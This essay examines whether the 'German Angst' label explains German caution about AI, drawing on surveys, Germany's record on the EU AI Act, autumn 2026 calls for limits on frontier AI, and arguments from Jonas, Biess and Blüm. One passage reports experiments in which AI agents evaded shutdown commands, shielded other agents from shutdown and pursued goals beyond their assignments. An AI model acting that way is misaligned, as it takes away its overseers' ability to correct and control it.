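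An earlier survey, however, casts doubt on Pew's figure for German trust. A few months before Pew's interviews, the polling firm Forsa asked 1,001 Germans how far they trusted policy in Germany and Europe to limit the possible harm from AI through laws. Sixty-eight percent had little or no confidence, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much by spring. Forsa's question drew attention to harm and Pew's did not, and Forsa asked during the government crisis of late 2024, which probably also lowered confidence. Because Pew asked the same question in every country, its ranking is more reliable than its 70 percent figure for Germany.

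Forsa also found that 72 percent of Germans had never heard of the AI Act, so German public demand for that specific law does not explain why it was passed.

### Germany's record on the AI Act

German governments have repeatedly tried to loosen the Act. In November 2023, when negotiators were close to a final text, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models (also called general-purpose models). They wanted developers to commit themselves to codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. The final law included binding duties for these models anyway, but Edinger writes that the three countries secured numerous exemptions and softer provisions in the last stage of the negotiations.

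Commercial interest explains this better than temperament. Germany had Aleph Alpha, the start-up in Kersting's failed project, France had Mistral, and both governments hoped for a European rival to OpenAI. Germany also acted together with France and Italy, which fits the stereotype poorly, since its government was no more cautious than theirs on the most contested question in the law.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and Germany missed the deadline. Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes this to the early end of Olaf Scholz's coalition in late 2024. The digital ministry had a draft ready in September 2025, and Wildberger brought the bill before the Bundestag in March 2026. A government especially afraid of AI would presumably have hurried, but a coalition's collapse can delay any bill,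 so the missed deadline is weak evidence either way.

Chancellor Merz was much more explicit when he opened the Hannover industrial fair in April 2026. He promised to work for lighter European rules and, if possible, to free industrial AI from the "too tight corset" of the Act. Edinger points out that AI used as a safety component in a machine counts as high-risk, and that a blanket exemption would remove most of the protection that comes with that status. Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, said that without the change the company would direct most of a planned one billion euros of AI investment to the United States and China. Gunther Kegel of the electrical industry association ZVEI called extra laws for industrial AI unnecessary for now.

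Merz can't grant the exemption himself, because changing the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. In April the Parliament was still negotiating over exemptions for particular sectors. His government was no keener on restraint by September, when Wildberger's ministry rejected a halt in AI development.

On this record, the German government is less cautious than its citizens, most of whom told YouGov that they would accept slower AI in return for effective rules. But a government's lobbying doesn't show how it feels about AI. A chancellor could want looser rules for assembly-line robots and still be very worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks.

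There is also fear among those who want to deregulate. Germany's economics minister called AI a "chance of survival" for German industry, which implies that its survival is in doubt. Lambsdorff defined German Angst as a fear of losing what one has taken for granted, which could well include a prosperous car industry. By that definition, Merz's promise would qualify as German Angst just as much as a demand for stricter rules would, so the phrase does little to explain either side.

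### Who called for limits in autumn 2026

The most prominent calls for restraint in autumn 2026 came from outside Germany, three of them on 30 November. Dario Amodei, whose September proposal had started the debate, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may surpass human ability and raise that limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

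The third call came from Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who wanted countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Earlier that month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, had published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that advanced models already showed signs of slipping out of human control, and that a runaway increase in machine intelligence could threaten human survival.

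It would be hard to attribute this to a German temperament. American executives, a British prime minister and a Chinese party journal have little in common culturally, yet they all voiced the same fear, one that critics of German Angst would find suspicious if a German expressed it.

Still, these examples come from a few powerful people and one journal, so they are weak evidence of how Americans or Chinese people in general feel. These people also had more occasion to speak than their German counterparts. Germany has no laboratory at the level of Anthropic or OpenAI, so no German executive could have delayed the next frontier model, whatever the German public wanted. People who build a technology may also see its dangers sooner, or see some advantage in talking about them.

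Governments that speak strongly about AI do not always regulate it strictly. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Companies in Germany, like those in the other 26 EU countries, already have to comply with the AI Act. Judged by the law in force, Germany is therefore more cautious than Britain, even if Germans were calm about AI in Pew's telephone survey.

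## How do German commentators answer the charge, and do the answers hold?

People who use "German Angst" against AI caution rarely spell out their argument, but the phrase implies that Germans are unusually fearful, that this fearfulness produces their view of AI, and that everyone else can therefore discount that view.

The surveys make it hard to claim that Germans are unusually afraid of AI, since Americans and Britons worried about it more. Even if Germans were unusually fearful, they might have other reasons for their opinions. Someone who is afraid of flying can still oppose a new runway because of the noise, and a German who objects to software that rejects job applicants may think it screens them poorly.

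Even if German caution about AI did come from fear, that wouldn't make it wrong. Treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false is called the genetic fallacy. But the origin does matter when people can't examine the reasons for a belief and have to take someone's word. Few people can judge for themselves whether an AI system might escape its developers' control, so it is fair to ask how reliable the people who warn about it have been.

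Calling a view Angst also prejudges it. The linguist Heidrun Deborah Kämper, writing in APuZ, argues that some words imply a call to action: *Sicherheit* (safety) is something to achieve and keep, while Angst is something to get rid of. In the same issue, Zwanzger lists the usual signs of pathological fear: it lasts too long, is too strong or comes too often, and above all it occurs where there is no real danger. By that standard, nobody can call German fear of AI pathological without first showing that AI is safe, which is still in dispute.

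### A diagnosis in place of a trade-off

Thomas A. Blüm addresses the phrase most directly. He argues that "German Angst" covers three different things, namely theories about trauma passed down from the war, European institutions built around precaution, and the rhetoric of people who want faster change, and so is not a coherent psychological diagnosis. He thinks the label is attached to AI regulation, as well as to the energy transition, digitalisation and military policy.

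Suppose a rule requires firms to test medical AI systems before selling them. Testing costs money and delays products that might help patients, but it may also catch errors that would hurt them. Officials can estimate both effects and might decide that the rule is too strict. Once a critic calls the rule German Angst, the debate shifts to the national psyche and nobody has to estimate either effect. Blüm calls this the psychologisation of trade-offs, and he thinks it may undermine the legitimacy of making one's own rules.

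A defender of the phrase could reply that the things Blüm separates may be connected. Anxious parents could raise anxious voters, who elect politicians who write cautious laws. Separating them doesn't rule that out. For AI, the history of the AI Act is better evidence against such a connection, since most Germans had never heard of the law and their government tried to weaken it.

Blüm concedes that precaution has drawbacks. Society forgoes benefits, and path dependence makes a choice hard to reverse once agencies and firms have adapted to it. He wants governments to weigh the risks of acting and of not acting together. That is sensible but harder than it sounds, because a patient whom a delayed product would have cured usually never finds out, while one harmed by faulty software can sue.

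### Can fear prevent what it imagines?

Biess goes further than Blüm and defends fear itself. At the end of his essay in APuZ, he describes the history of the Federal Republic as one of catastrophes that did not happen, and suggests that fearing a catastrophe may help to prevent it.

Biess's best example is democracy. West Germans had seen one republic fall, and for decades the centre-right and the centre-left each suspected the other of wanting "a different republic". He thinks this suspicion worked as an early-warning system and kept the political order surprisingly stable. He also gives the peace movement some credit for the INF Treaty, because the movement pressured Western politicians to respond to Mikhail Gorbachev's disarmament proposals.

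When a feared catastrophe doesn't happen, the fear may have helped prevent it or may have been groundless. To credit the fear, one has to show that it led to some measure and that the measure averted the harm. With acid rain, one can show at least that fear led to emission cuts. With the INF Treaty, people dispute the steps, since NATO's supporters say that deploying the missiles, which the protesters opposed, gave the West something to trade away. Nobody can trace these steps for superintelligence yet.

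Biess acknowledges that fear can also serve bad causes. Much of his essay concerns right-wing populists who attach diffuse fears to visible people, such as refugees and Muslims, and turn the fear into hatred. Kämper quotes Frauke Petry, then leader of the far-right AfD, telling a party congress in 2015 that the party needed fearful people to move majorities. Biess therefore prefers fears that don't single out scapegoats. This is a good test of whether a fear is likely to lead to violence, but not of whether it is well founded, so KI-Angst could easily pass it and still be mistaken.

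His point that the opponents of nuclear power now look rational has a similar limit. If what counts as rational has shifted once, it can shift again, and a country that wants cheap electricity for data centres may regret closing its reactors. Because such verdicts can change, there is good reason to hesitate before calling anyone hysterical, but this doesn't show that the people accused of hysteria are right.

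Biess argues that the fears of the old Federal Republic were tied to particular places, such as the building site at Brokdorf, which made the dangers seem controllable. The main fears since 2000, he argues, have had no particular location. He was not writing about AI, but the observation fits it well. A German who worries about superintelligence has no comparable site in Germany to protest at, because the companies that train the most capable models are in the United States and China.

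### Giving the bad forecast priority

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who left Germany in 1933, gave a more principled argument for listening to fear. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology can damage human life as a whole and that its effects reach further than anyone can predict. He wanted people to give forecasts of disaster more weight than forecasts of great benefit when both are uncertain and humanity's existence is at stake.

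Jonas accepted that almost every action puts someone else's interests at some risk, but he thought nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, since it isn't theirs to lose. He allowed an all-or-nothing gamble to avert the worst evil, as when a country fights for its survival, but not to achieve even the greatest improvement, because people can live without the improvement. He also thought that technical developments gather momentum, so people are freer to refuse the first step than the later ones.

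The fear Jonas called for is nearly the opposite of German Angst. He named his method a "heuristics of fear", and his German word for fear was Furcht. He thought that fear for people not yet born doesn't come by itself, so we have a duty to imagine their situation and let it move us. In the stereotype, Germans have too much fear, and it does come by itself. Jonas also foresaw that prophets of doom would be mocked when their predictions failed. He wrote that they prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so their later embarrassment may be to their credit. If he had written a few years later, he could have used Waldsterben as an example.

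Jonas tells people to heed the bad forecast, but he doesn't say which one to heed when there are terrible forecasts on both sides. If democracies stop developing advanced AI, a dictatorship might get there first. Amodei, who called for the slowdown in September, shares this worry and suggests export controls on AI chips, as Hagendorff and colleagues report. The rule also needs some minimum of plausibility, since almost any invention could conceivably end in disaster. And it applies only to ultimate stakes, so it doesn't justify German caution about software that sorts job applications.

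The precautionary principle (*Vorsorgeprinzip*) is milder. It holds that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. West Germany adopted it in its environmental policy in the 1970s. At the 1992 United Nations summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This wide acceptance of a principle with German roots could mean that the Germans saw its value early, or that their anxiety spread to other countries.

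The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, including the precautions, because inaction carries risks as well. Germany's closure of its nuclear plants, for example, removed the risk of a reactor accident, but the country burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and air pollution from coal kills people. The objection applies less to the Rio wording, which refers to cost-effective measures. But then somebody has to work out the costs and benefits, which is roughly what Blüm recommends.

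### Accepting the diagnosis

Other Germans, like Kersting and Rüde, accept the charge and want the country to get over its fear. The Bankenverband, the association of Germany's private banks, also treats German Angst as real and asks whether it is a competitive disadvantage. It grants that hesitation over new technology is not purely German, but says that an index by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared national cultures, shows that Germany has a very high level of "uncertainty avoidance".

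Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index is probably the closest thing to a measurement of German Angst, and it only weakly supports the stereotype. Germany scores 65, well above the United States (46) and Britain (35), but France and Spain both score 86. The original figures come from questionnaires that IBM gave its employees around 1970. Hofstede also warned against confusing uncertainty avoidance with risk avoidance. Someone who hates unclear rules may still take risks, such as driving at 200 kilometres an hour on the autobahn.

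The Institute for Social Science Research in Munich surveyed more than 4,000 employees about digitalisation and the move away from fossil fuels, and added case studies in key industries. Euro Security's *Transformation is not failing because of ‘German Angst’* (2026) reports that the study traced the obstacles to innovation to companies rather than to national psychology. The Hans Böckler Foundation, which paid for the study, is close to the trade unions and might prefer to hear that employees are not the problem. But the BMW manager who complained of AI projects stuck at the pilot stage also described a problem within companies.

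The remedy depends on who is right. If companies are badly organised, telling their staff to be braver won't help much. And if Germans are too fearful, they still shouldn't aim for no fear. Zwanzger cites the Yerkes-Dodson law, an old finding in psychology that people perform best at a medium level of fear and that too little can do as much harm as too much.

### What a habit of alarm does to a warning

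Suppose Germans do raise the alarm too easily. How much should others then discount a German warning? Imagine 1,000 possible dangers, of which 100 are real. A careful group and an alarmist group both warn of 80 of the real dangers. The careful group also warns of 90 of the 900 false ones, and the alarmist group warns of 360.

| Invented example | Careful group | Alarmist group |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 100 real dangers | 80 | 80 |
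| Warnings about the 900 false dangers | 90 | 360 |
| Chance that a danger is real if the group warns of it | 47% | 18% |
| Chance that a danger is real if the group is silent | 2% | 4% |

The alarmists' warning is much weaker evidence, but it still raises the probability from 10 percent to about 18. It would be no evidence at all only if the group warned of false dangers as often as of real ones, and evidence against the danger only if the group warned of false ones more often, which not even the harshest critics accuse Germans of doing. So a reputation for German Angst could justify taking a German warning less seriously, but never treating it as evidence of safety. Whether 18 percent is enough to act on depends on how serious the danger is. That risk would be far too high for a reactor, even though it would hardly justify cancelling a picnic.

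If the careful group then warned of the same danger, the probability would rise from 18 percent to 64, provided the two groups had reached their views independently. They often haven't, and German commentators who get their fears from American blog posts add little to what the Americans have already said.

Nobody has measured these rates for Germans. The usual lists of German fears can't supply them, because people compile them from fears they consider silly. A fair count would also include dangers Germans overlooked. Before 2022, for example, successive German governments were relaxed about the country's dependence on Russian gas, despite warnings from Poland and the United States.

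Anyone who can check the reasons for a warning doesn't need this arithmetic. Hagendorff, for instance, bases his concern partly on experiments in which AI agents evaded shutdown commands, protected other agents from being shut down, and pursued goals beyond their assignments. The results don't depend on whether Hagendorff is an anxious person, and other researchers can repeat such experiments and debate how much they reveal about AI in ordinary use.

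### Autumn 2026: alarm from America

In September 2026 Germans faced this problem from the other side, because the loudest warnings came from American companies. Amodei had called for a slowdown, and B.T. reported that two Anthropic employees had described the technology as a threat to humanity. *Menschengecodete Krise* (Kilg, 2026), a commentary for the *taz*, began with AI developer Jacob Coxon's warning that we could all be dead by the end of the decade. Kilg remarked that the debate about uncontrolled systems was nothing new.

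Several German commentators responded by looking at who was speaking, much as critics of German Angst do. Schmollack (2026), in *Kommt mal wieder runter!* ("Calm down!"), also for the *taz*, suspected that the panic was more a marketing strategy than a sign of real danger. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Die Berichte über den Weltuntergang scheinen übertrieben* (2026), published the same day, said that the reports of the end of the world were exaggerated and that the companies wanted regulation on their own terms. In October, Sander (2026), in *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst*, called the claim that AI could wipe out humanity ridiculous and said the actual threat was much more immediate.

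These suspicions are reasonable up to a point. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way, just like a warning from a group that warns of everything. The danger is therefore as likely as it was before the company spoke. Anyone who calls it ridiculous needs a separate argument about the technology rather than the people who sell it.

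Others in the German press wanted the state to act. Winkelmann (2026), in *Wer haftet, wenn die KI uns umbringen will?* ("Who is liable if AI wants to kill us?"), complained that every egg cooker is regulated while AI is not. The complaint overlooks the AI Act, but two facts in Rudl's *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik* make it less of an exaggeration. The EU relaxed the Act's duties for high-risk AI in May 2026, and the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability law in 2025. Rudl advises taking the companies seriously but not at their word. He leaves open whether an apocalypse is near, and thinks the companies' treatment of personal data, copyright and people living next to data centres is reason enough to rein them in.

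The government tried to reassure people. On 15 September Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026) said in its headline that the government took the warnings very seriously. In the same report Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister under Wildberger, said that Europe focused too much on regulation and that the complicated AI Act had not brought developers to Europe. Whether it attracts developers is an odd test of a safety law, though the Act's supporters had also promised that it would be good for business. Three weeks later n-tv's *Bundesregierung warnt, aber der Weltuntergang fällt derzeit aus* (2026) described the government and the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection organisation, as spreading "constructive optimism". The public remained worried, judging by Bitkom's November survey.

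None of these articles has "German Angst" in its headline or introduction. Drosdowski (2026), in *Das KI-Kartenhaus*, comes closest, with a headline about a wave of "KI-Furcht" and whether everyone should now panic. "German Angst" would have been an awkward phrase here because Americans were raising the alarm and many of the people playing it down were German.

In October, Fersen objected to the claim that warnings about AI are marketing. He writes for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, named after a Social Democrat who spoke at the 1981 peace demonstration in Bonn. Fersen argues that Germans who dismiss the warnings sound like accelerationists, people who want AI development to go faster, and he quotes two Americans to show the resemblance. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that many of those who warn about AI are "paid to be doomers", and in another essay he called the precautionary principle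 an enemy. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that suited it. The *Stuttgarter Zeitung* expressed a similar suspicion a year later.

However, an argument isn't wrong just because Andreessen also makes it, so Fersen comes close to the genetic fallacy himself. He also argues that if warnings raised share prices, the industry would encourage them instead of spending money to fight them. He cites the 100-million-dollar campaign fund that Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI set up in 2025 for politicians friendly to AI. But Brockman was also one of the two OpenAI leaders who proposed limits on AI in November 2026. A company can evidently warn about future machines while opposing laws on its present ones, which is roughly what the sceptics suspect.

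Fersen is more convincing when he turns to people with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind today's AI, said in his Nobel banquet speech that we have no idea whether we can stay in control. Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit to work on safer systems. In October 2025 both signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public consents. Neither man is German, so the stereotype doesn't explain their warnings, and the marketing theory doesn't either.
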